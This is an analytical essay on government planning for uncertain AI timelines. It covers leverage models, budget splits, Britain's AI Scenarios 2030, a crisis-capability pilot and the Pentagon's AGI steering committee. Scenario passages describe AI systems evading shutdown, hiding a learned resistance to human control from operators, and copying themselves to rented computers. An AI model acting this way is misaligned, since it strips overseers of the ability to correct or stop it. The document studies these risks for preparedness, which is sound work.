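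Slow projects can also keep most of their value despite the risk that transformative AI arrives before they pay off. Ord reckons that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of an earlier arrival at one in five, which leaves the book with 80 percent of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for this risk, because the best option is often several times better than the alternatives.

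The discount depends on the forecast, and under Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast it would have been about half. At that discount, a treaty ten times as valuable as the best quick alternative would still be worth pursuing, but one only one and a half times as valuable would not. Ord adds that people dread spending years on something that sudden progress makes obsolete. They may well regret it if that happens, but that would not mean they had decided wrongly.

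### Probability and leverage

Hedging makes sense only if effort achieves more in some futures than in others. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor examine whether it does in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they call a rough research note. Leverage is how much a given effort achieves if AI arrives at a given time, and they argue that effort should follow

probability × leverage

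They set probability aside and compare leverage in three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

People usually give two reasons to focus on short timelines. Few people are preparing for them, so each extra researcher or dollar achieves more, and an AI takeover is more likely if transformative AI arrives soon, so there is more risk to remove. *Timelines to what?*, an essay in the newsletter Multiplier, adds an argument from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that work on short timelines is easier to target because people probably already know which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter.

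On the other hand, money, researchers and knowledge accumulate over time. MacAskill and Taylor note that the effective altruism community, which funds much work on AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates it would have roughly two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would probably be spending more by then too, so the best opportunities might be gone.

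MacAskill and Taylor also consider what happens after a takeover has been prevented, which they think others have neglected. Preventing one is worth more if the future that follows is a good one:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future without takeover

value of improving the future = improvement in its value × probability of avoiding takeover

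If transformative AI arrives later, progress will probably be slower once AI research is automated, which would give institutions more warning and make it harder for a small group to seize power. But a later arrival would also give China more time to overtake the United States, and it would prolong the period when AI could help engineer a pandemic but no one has yet used more advanced AI to prevent one.

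To weigh these effects, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities for each scenario, assuming that AI does not take over, and multiplied the four together. "Extreme concentration of power" means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. "Good enough values" are values that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection.

| Estimate | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
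|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect well or to reach compromises | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

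Taylor and MacAskill both value the future most highly in the 2035 scenario. Taylor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this does not change the ranking. The future is worth 29 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's estimates, and 54 percent more on MacAskill's. If the two scenarios are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 points on MacAskill's.

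The Forethought note says that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. It expresses less confidence about funders, because new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and it advises them to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. For work that improves the future in other ways, it tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years, since a takeover is then less likely to undo the improvement.

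The numbers are weak evidence for any of this. MacAskill and Taylor describe several of them as guesses, and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day. Their estimates of the chance that people with good enough values would have power differ by more than a factor of three. The year 2045 does badly mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence, and both authors put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50 percent if China becomes dominant. The Chinese government is unlikely to plan on that basis, and few governments assess policies by their effect on the far future. The structure of the model is more useful to governments than its results, because averting one disaster does achieve less if another is likely to follow.

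Leverage can also change an allocation a great deal. *Timelines to what?* starts from Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will fall, with 15 percent before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. It then weights effort in the two middle periods equally, effort in the earliest period three times as heavily, and effort in the last period a third as heavily. After rescaling to 100 percent, the shares are 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent.

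These weights come from an internal survey in 2024 that asked a slightly different question, and the author concedes that they may be totally wrong. If the weights were 1.5 and two-thirds instead of 3 and one-third, the shares would be 24, 27, 21 and 28 percent, and the case for concentrating on the years before 2029 would disappear.

### Dividing a budget of 100

If nobody knows the right weights, it may seem pointless to calculate an allocation at all. A small example suggests otherwise. Suppose a government has 100 units to divide between programmes for an early, a middle and a late arrival, and gives these periods probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent. It thinks that effort has a leverage of 3 if AI arrives early and 1 otherwise. (All of these numbers are invented.) Returns diminish, so that x units spent on a period produce a benefit of √x, and four times the money buys twice the result.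 The expected benefit is

0.2 × 3 × √(early) + 0.5 × 1 × √(middle) + 0.3 × 1 × √(late)

where each square root is of the units spent on that period. The last column of the table recalculates the benefit in case the government is wrong about leverage, and an early arrival offers no more of it than the others.

| Early / middle / late | Reason for the division | Expected benefit | Benefit if early leverage is only 1 |
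|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 / 0 | Bet on the likeliest period | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | Bet on the highest probability × leverage | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 / 50 / 30 | Follow probability alone | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | Divide equally | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| 51 / 36 / 13 | Maximise expected benefit | 8.4 | 5.5 |

If the government's estimates of leverage are right, both bets do worse than every mixture. When it spends all 100 units on the middle period, the last unit adds only 0.025 to the expected benefit, while the first unit spent on an early arrival would have added 0.6. The government gains by moving money between periods until the last unit adds the same amount in each. It then spends about 51 units on the early period, 36 on the middle and 13 on the late.

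Misjudging leverage does much less harm than betting everything on one timeline. An equal division, which ignores both probability and leverage, achieves 97 percent of the best possible result. If early leverage is really 1, the 51/36/13 division still produces 5.5 out of a possible 6.2. A government can therefore do reasonably well with rough guesses if it does not put all its effort into one timeline.

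This result depends on diminishing returns. If every unit achieved as much as the one before, the government should spend everything on the early period, where probability times leverage is 0.6, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 for the others. Splitting the money can also fail when programmes need a minimum size. A small country that divides its money among three computing centres may end up with no useful one, and would do better to finish one and share other work with allies. Sarma and colleagues think evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research are particularly valuable when countries coordinate them.

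The example also assumes, not quite accurately, that the government spends everything now and that work for one period is useless in the others. If AI comes late, a team formed to deal with an early arrival can move to other problems, and there will be time to change plans. Some people conclude that one should work on short timelines now and leave the long ones for later, but certain projects take years no matter how much money they receive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the examples of agreements to share power and improvements to slow-moving institutions, which are feasible only if people work on them before AI sharply accelerates research. It seems sensible to spend the money for a late arrival on such projects first and hold back the rest.

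### Gambles that suit only one timeline

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, people working on AI governance debated whether AGI in five to ten years would call for a different strategy from AGI in fifteen to twenty. Those who thought so expected AGI before 2030 to come from one of the fewer than fifteen companies already pursuing it, and thought national policy would probably move too slowly to help much. For that case, they recommended working on the companies' own governance and persuading senior researchers to take the risks seriously. If AGI came later, they expected that more companies and some governments would have joined the race, and that China would be more likely to lead it. They thought it would then make more sense to train newcomers, build ties with Chinese researchers and work with national governments.

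They also argued that short timelines justify taking more risks. If the founders available to start an important organisation are good but not ideal, a funder who expects AGI in twenty years can wait for better ones, but a funder who expects it in seven should perhaps support those available.

The main objection was that this treats a timeline as a single date rather than a probability distribution. Moving the median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any particular year by only a few percentage points, which is too little to justify overhauling a strategy. Gambles look attractive to someone who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive early, but under a wider distribution, the gains if it arrives early do not make up for the losses if it arrives late. Defenders of the risky strategy agreed that large funders should consider the whole distribution. They thought this was too much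 work for individuals and small organisations, which need a date to work towards, and they also considered people in AI governance too cautious.

The objection is right about some gambles but not others. Suppose a gamble gains 10 units if AI arrives within five years and loses 4 if it does not. It is worth taking only if the chance of AI arriving by then is above 4/14, or about 29 percent. Ord's forecast of one in five is below that threshold, while Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 was above it. If the loss were 2 units, the threshold would fall to about 17 percent, and the gamble would be worth taking on Ord's forecast too.

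It matters whether a measure would merely be wasted if transformative AI came late or would do damage. The portfolio example covers only waste. In his Forethought essay, Ord warns against statements that will make people feel one's position is discredited if AI comes late. A minister who tries to get a bill passed by announcing that AGI will arrive by 2028 takes this risk, because the public may ignore the next warning if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

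The participants also disagreed about how governments would act. Some expected them to do the least that would satisfy voters. Others compared AI with cyber weapons, which private firms largely develop but states fund, regulate and direct. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, well before 2030, but this does not show that the law reduces the gravest risks. An outsider choosing where to work may reasonably treat the slowness of governments as fixed, but a government should not, because it can change its own procedures.

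### What carries over to governments

Most of this advice is for philanthropists and people choosing careers, but some of it suits governments better. Unlike a person, a government can do several jobs at once, so it can run an evaluation team that assumes transformative AI will arrive in two years alongside treaty negotiations that assume ten. Ord argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that governments should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeline, and that individuals need not hedge across all of them. Delaney adds that people with identical forecasts should still specialise differently, with those in key government posts concentrating on very short timelines and those still at school on longer ones. Department heads therefore don't have to agree on a date before starting work.

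The argument from neglect carries over less well to governments. A private donor usually spends too little to change total spending on preparations for an early arrival by much, but a government may spend enough to do so. Once it funds these preparations properly, they are no longer neglected, and additional money achieves less. Applying a multiplier of three from a survey meant for donors to an entire national budget would be a mistake.

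Governments also have less reason to save money and let it grow, because they can tax or borrow when they need more. Experienced staff are harder to get. According to the Forethought note, a shortage of talent is likely to limit what people can do on short timelines more than a shortage of money, and this is probably true of governments too. Governments may even gain influence over AI companies if AI arrives late. MacAskill and Taylor expect the AI safety community to lose some of its influence in that case, partly because governments are more likely to have taken control of the leading projects by then.

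Slow programmes can also produce something useful before they finish. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that, because timelines are uncertain, AI developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they can put in place if AGI arrives soon. Governments could design their long programmes similarly. For instance, a ten-year plan to create an AI inspectorate might put a few trained inspectors to work in its first year, so that the plan would keep some of its value if transformative AI arrived early.

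## Britain's scenarios for 2030 and the test of state capabilities

The break-even rule and the divided budget both need at least a rough probability for when transformative AI will arrive. British officials have instead tried describing several futures in detail, without assigning probabilities, and asking departments how their policies would fare in each. The main result so far is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published on 15 June. The office wrote it with the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The report is not a statement of government policy. It leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can use the scenarios to test their own policies.

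### Five futures

The office began with six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and are very hard to foresee. They are how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share access to the best systems, how secure the systems are, how much people use them, how many workers they displace, and how far countries cooperate. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty. The scores are relative to what is plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than today's, and a 5 for security still means some malicious use.

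The office developed its method for turning such uncertainties into stories in 2023, for an earlier set of scenarios. That set had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which makes 32 combinations. Analysts removed the combinations with inconsistent outcomes, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In 2026 the office kept this framework but updated the evidence and rewrote the stories.

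AI capability follows one of three trajectories. If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all code and does software and cybersecurity jobs that would take an experienced person days, but it needs occasional human help and is weak at open-ended work. If progress continues at its present rate, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and completes projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, because automated AI research has set off rapid self-improvement.

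| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good, since a 5 for displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. (The scores come from the scenario narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

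In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and good data slow progress after 2028, and a market correction that year holds back British growth without causing a recession. Firms adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity, and the few people who lose work are mostly junior. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download and modify have nearly caught up with the best private ones. This gives businesses cheap AI, but criminals also use it to run cyberattacks lasting weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then accumulate resources and evade shutdown.

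Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also assume the same level of AI capability. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, partly because of law and custom and partly because computing power is scarce. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of their remote jobs from 2029, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Unemployment rises to recession levels. Consumers spend less and profits flow to American AI companies, which cancels almost all the growth Britain would have gained.

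In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts from 2029. The American government and the leading companies control the best systems in partnership, and close allies get limited access several months later. China is close behind, so the rivals neglect safety. The leading AI has learned during training to resist human control, hides this from its operators, and already runs critical systems. The economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

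Comparing scenarios that share a level of AI capability is more instructive than comparing the extremes. A finance ministry that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still not know whether to plan for Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy. Slow Burn and Open Frontier also share a level of capability but differ on security, so slow progress would not guarantee safety. These contrasts show how much a forecast of AI's arrival leaves undecided, but they are not evidence about how the economy behaves, because the office built them into the scenarios on purpose. The office advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, since the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before AGI is reached.

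The five scenarios do not fully cover either the fast or the slow forecasts. Under the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, AI could outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, at least a year earlier than in Take-Off. The office could not have known this, because it published its scenarios five months before METR reported on Anthropic, but a department that uses them now should add a faster one. All five scenarios also stop in 2030, apart from short notes on the following decade, so a minister who agrees with Ord's median of 2038 will find little about the years that matter most to him.

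*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a 2026 OECD paper, uses the same horizon. The Government Office for Science cites it and thanks its lead author, Hamish Hobbs, among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British scenarios. The two exercises are therefore not independent, which would make any agreement between them weaker evidence.

The office also lists findings that recur in most of the scenarios. AI will become more capable and could bring large benefits, but without government intervention it could also do serious, "potentially even existential" harm. Office work will change even if unemployment stays low. A few large companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI, adoption will rise unevenly, and rivalry between countries will persist. Some of these findings imply judgments about likelihood, although the office decided not to estimate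 it. If the office expects the market to stay highly concentrated, it must consider Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete, less likely than the other scenarios in that respect. Departments could plan better if they knew how large the office thinks that difference in likelihood is.

### What changed from the first set

The earlier scenarios appear in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. The office developed them quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that it might have missed some evidence and that parts would soon be out of date. It also deliberately made all five scenarios difficult. They excluded government action, which most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require.

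The biggest change is in what counts as slow progress. In the first set's slowest scenario, AI Disappoints, AI has improved only somewhat since the early 2020s, and investors are looking for the next big development. In its successor, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code. The office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies could find new uses for existing systems even without radical improvements.

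The office added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with opportunities. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which open-source models caused serious harm through misuse and accidents. The office moved some of those themes into Take-Off, which is bleaker than the scenario it replaced, with a security score of 1 instead of 4. The office also scored labour displacement separately, because firms can use AI widely without dismissing many people.

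In the first report, the office named three "low regret" areas where action would help in any of its scenarios: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely, and strengthening international collaboration. These are closer to aims than to measures, and none has a cost estimate. In 2026 the office asked departments to identify for themselves the actions that recur across scenarios.

The first set of scenarios was more than a year old when it came out, and the office replaced it fourteen months later. Scenarios about AI go out of date almost as fast as forecasts do, so any government that relies on them needs to schedule the next revision.

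### How departments are meant to use them

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In "backcasting", a department chooses the future it wants in 2030 and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In "stress-testing", it runs a policy through all five scenarios, notes where it fails, and looks for changes that would help in several of them. In the third exercise, it adds a shock to a scenario. For example, a department that relies on safety checks by government and the leading laboratories might suppose that nobody can check a general-purpose system across all its uses.

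The office also suggests that departments ask how they would know which future they were moving towards, and what they would have to measure. These measurements could serve as triggers, which are observable conditions that start a response or a review. The office leaves each department to choose its own triggers.

The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. It assumed a high level of AI capability because it considered the question for the health service to be how to deploy, govern and get value from advanced AI, not whether it will exist. It therefore kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each to more extreme conditions, and examined the effects on patients, staff, health care, social care and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check whether the results were credible.

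This made the exercise more relevant to health policy, but it also removed the two scenarios in which progress slows. Testing a hospital strategy against the remaining three can show whether it would fail if AI advanced quickly, but not whether it would waste money if AI advanced slowly. In effect, the department gave slow progress a probability of zero, although the office had tried to avoid assigning probabilities.

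### Testing policies without probabilities

Stress-testing is part of a wider approach called decision-making under deep uncertainty. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) contrast this approach with "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials estimate which dangers are most likely and most harmful, then prepare for those. Planners using the wider approach test each policy against many futures without assigning probabilities, and keep the policies that perform acceptably in most of them. They also agree in advance on what signs would lead them to revise the plan. Versions of this approach have shaped American defence planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection.

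Minimax regret is one way to choose without probabilities, and a pass mark is a simpler one. Suppose a government scores three measures from 0 to 10 in each of the British scenarios and treats 4 as a pass. (The scores are invented.)

| Measure | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team that evaluates AI systems | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
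| Retraining for office workers | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Legal power to shut down data centres | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The evaluation team passes in every scenario, so ministers can approve it without agreeing on a timeline. Retraining passes in three, and the government might try to redesign it to do less badly in Take-Off. The shutdown power passes only in Take-Off, where it is worth more than anything else in the table. A planner who only counted passes would discard it, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest adding cheap protection against the most severe futures as a second criterion, alongside usefulness in many futures.

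### The national risk assessment and the influenza plans

Britain's usual way of ranking risks does depend on likelihoods. The National Security Risk Assessment is a classified account of the most serious acute risks to the country, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version. A lead department estimates the likelihood and impact of each risk. Planners also work from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form the risk could take.

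According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. They argue that this leaves out the novel, highly uncertain dangers of advanced AI. The cut-offs may have changed, since their sources for them date from 2018 and 2021. The UK government (2025) has reported extensive reforms to the assessment in recent years, and *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report*, from the Cabinet Office, gives the horizon as two to five years.

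The length of the horizon matters considerably because Ord's probability of transformative AI roughly doubles between a three-year horizon and a five-year one. The likelihood floor is less of an obstacle. His one chance in five over five years is roughly 4 percent a year, so even if only one arrival in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the annual likelihood would be about 1 in 25,000, well above the floor. Finding a department willing to defend any such number is probably harder than meeting the floor.

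Mengesha and colleagues report that the British government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that does its damage gradually. The Cabinet Office also discusses AI among longer-term challenges and mentions jobs, cyberattacks, deepfakes and loss of trust. But a system that escaped its operators' control would be an emergency, not the kind of gradual threat that the government's analysis of chronic risks deals with.

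Mengesha and colleagues' main example of failed preparation is Britain's pandemic planning before COVID-19. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this made the response ineffective. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that its reasonable worst case for a pandemic was based on influenza, and reports that planners now consider all five routes of transmission.

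This is good evidence against preparing for only one version of a danger, but weaker evidence against estimating likelihoods. Officials were right to rank a pandemic so high, and they could have made the same mistake without estimating any probabilities if every pandemic in their scenarios had been influenza. A government that prepared only for an AI system escaping from a laboratory might likewise have nothing ready for one that criminals were running on rented computers.

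The government has begun to supplement its ranking of risks with a National Capabilities Assessment, which examines how well the state could respond to emergencies. In 2026 the assessment covered all 23 of Britain's response capabilities, and for the first time reviewers deliberately looked for weaknesses in it. Mengesha and colleagues consider it the only current way for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. But the assessment has no set of AI scenarios to work from, and the government has not made any body responsible for deciding which capabilities such a crisis would require.

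### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues in the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, published a small trial of how to fill this gap. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each kind they set three questions with two possible answers, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyber threats, they asked whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the capability, and whether the AI acts alone or waits for human approval.

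Fixing the questions beforehand makes it harder for a team to fill the collection with the scenarios it fears most. The American government once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Some bias remains, because Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe scenario when several fitted a combination, and another team might have asked different questions. Eight scenarios for each of four crises would make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

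They define a capability as a function that a government applies to a target. "Contain" applied to "deployment", for instance, means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. Their list has 65 such pairs. For every capability and scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Is it applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it deployable, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
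- Is it necessary, meaning that no realistic substitute exists and the response would fail without it?

If the capability applies, the rater also scores its effectiveness from 1 (no different from doing nothing) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis), and its side effects from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe harm to others or harm that lasts for years). Raters give their reasons before their scores.

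Suppose that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented computers, and the capability in question is a power to contain it by cutting off that computing. A rater might decide that the power is applicable and necessary, but not deployable, because the government would need a new law. Effectiveness could be 3 and side effects 2, since other customers would lose service. These ratings are invented, as is the assumption that the scenario threatens a global catastrophe but not human extinction. Mengesha and colleagues then apply five decision rules, which would treat the example as follows:

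| Rule | The capability counts if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | It is applicable, effectiveness is at least 2, and side effects are at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness is 3 and side effects are at most 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are 1 | No |
| Load-bearing | It is necessary and effectiveness is at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | It is load-bearing and the scenario is existential | No |

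A capability's result under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it counts. Ministers who disagree about how much risk or collateral damage to accept can therefore apply different rules to the same ratings.

Mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if a larger study confirms this, a government could start on both capabilities before settling its attitude to risk. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in only 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed system counted in 32 percent, the highest share of any capability.

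Four of the five rules accept an effectiveness of 2, which favours coordination because it helps at least somewhat in nearly any emergency. The fifth rule requires a higher score and gives a different answer, so the agreement among the other four is weaker support for coordination than it appears. A government that followed the majority might coordinate very well but be unable to switch anything off. It would be better to start with coordination, because it is cheap, and to judge containment separately.

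By the team's ratings, all but one of the capabilities it assessed would generally need preparation before the crisis. The shortfall was largest for loss of control, where the need exceeded what a government could improvise in 62 percent of the combinations of capability and scenario. The figure was 57 percent for concentration of power. It was lower for biological threats (38 percent) and cyber threats (36 percent), where existing institutions could handle more of the response.

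Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, and Mengesha and colleagues infer that a single gap could make the whole response fail. If they are right, the earlier budget example's assumption of diminishing returns does not hold for this kind of crisis. Eleven of the twelve capabilities might achieve very little without the last, which would add more than the other eleven combined. A government that could not afford all twelve might do better to spend its money on prevention.

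These figures are all tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. A complete exercise would require 65 × 28 = 1,820 assessments from each rater, or thousands for a panel. Mengesha and colleagues tested language models as additional raters, but say the models' ratings must first be checked against expert judgement. They describe their own ranking as one they "hold lightly". The trial shows that a small team can carry out the method, but governments cannot yet use its results to decide what to buy.

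Mengesha and colleagues also checked their crises against the five British scenarios and found that each could occur in at least two. They conclude that the capabilities are "no-regret" even under the government's own scenarios. That conclusion is too strong, because a capability that is useful in two futures may go unused in the other three, and most of their crises fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. Many of the capabilities might not meet the standard for a low-regret measure.

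Two of their recommendations probably do meet that standard. They advise governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis, and to check which contacts at AI companies, regulators and allied governments would take part in a response. A government could do both within months at almost no cost, so they make sense even on the shortest timelines. Research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, supports the advice. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built such networks only after the crisis had begun.

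### How much to spend

A government can use scenarios to discover what it might need, but not to work out how much to spend. The scores in the invented table of three measures would be the same whether Take-Off had a 2 percent or a 40 percent chance, but a finance minister would want to spend far more on the shutdown power if the chance were 40 percent.

This problem remains even if planners leave out probabilities, because choosing which scenarios to include implicitly weights them. Suppose a measure costs 3 units, averts 10 units of harm in Take-Off, and achieves nothing in the other four scenarios. If officials weight all five scenarios equally, the average benefit is 2 units and they reject the measure. If they drop the two slow scenarios, as the health department did, the average rises to 3.3 units and they approve it, even though they have learned nothing new about AI. Mengesha and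 colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and add that explicit weights would require the kind of prediction their method is meant to avoid.

The same problem affects measures that pass in every scenario. An evaluation team of twenty might be worth having in all five futures, while a team of two hundred is worth its cost only in Open Frontier and Take-Off. The stress test supports having a team, but the case for the other 180 people depends on how likely those two futures are. A government could instead set a standard, such as being able to contain a rogue system within a day, and pay whatever that costs, but it would still have to decide whether the danger was likely enough to justify the expense.

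Governments can compromise by using scenarios to list possible measures, then setting the budget with the break-even rule and a range of probabilities. The measure that costs 3 units and averts 10 is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 30 percent. Estimates for Take-Off should be lower than those for transformative AI by 2030, since the scenario also requires an arms race and a system that deceives its operators.

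## The Pentagon's committee on artificial general intelligence

The British government left its departments to decide how to use its scenarios, but the US Congress has ordered one department to plan for AGI. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and members add AI provisions to it that might fail as separate bills.

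The section takes no position on when AGI will arrive. Jim Mitre, who helped the Pentagon set up its AI office before he joined RAND, had argued for planning this way in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). He did not know whether AGI was close but thought its consequences would be so large that the government should prepare anyway, and he worried that the government was not well prepared.

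### What the law requires

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer, co-chair the committee. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who runs the Pentagon's AI office. The under secretary for policy has no seat, which is odd because the committee has to write policy and assess rival countries. The secretary of defense can add more officials, but the law reserves no seat for AI companies or civilian agencies.

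The committee has six duties. It must analyse where AI is heading "across multiple time horizons", including AI agents, new chip designs and the infrastructure that future systems would need. It must assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and separately work out how to defend against such use. It must study how military networks, training and command would change if the department adopted advanced AI.

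The committee's other two duties are to write a policy and a strategy. The "proactive policy" must cover how to evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than any that exist, and how to reduce their risks. The strategy for adopting advanced AI must keep people in charge of appropriate decisions "to the extent practical", address how they could override the AI, estimate the money and staff required, and set measurable goals.

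The secretary had until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

### From Senate bill to law

Most of this comes from the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025 with one Democratic co-sponsor. Rounds is a Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. The provision was still called the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the committee version that Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* describes. Congress changed the name and other parts of the provision before passing it.

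| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Forecasting | "Current trajectory" of AI | Forecast trajectory across multiple time horizons |
| Policy for systems beyond today's | Not required | Required |
| Safeguards | Ethical and policy guardrails | Ethical, policy and technical guardrails, with attention to human override |
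| Resources | Includes new funding methods, such as purchase commitments and loans | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |
| Deadlines and end date | 1 April 2026, 31 January 2027, 31 December 2027 | The same |

Asking for several time horizons allows committee members to do the work whether they expect AGI in 2028 or in 2050. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that the final law leaves AGI undefined. The committee therefore does not have to argue over whether a given system qualifies, but it also has no threshold at which its plans should take effect. The phrase "more advanced than any existing" is a poor substitute, since the standard rises whenever a company builds a better model.

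The bill took months to pass, but its dates stayed the same. When Rounds introduced it, the department would have had eight months to set up the committee. By the time it became law, the department had three and a half months left.

### What has happened since April 2026

It is not publicly known whether the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that as of 30 June no public material showed whether the department had set it up on time or held a first meeting, and nothing appears to have been published since. The department does not have to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that it missed the deadline. If the committee has met, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman should be leading it, but who does the daily work is not public.

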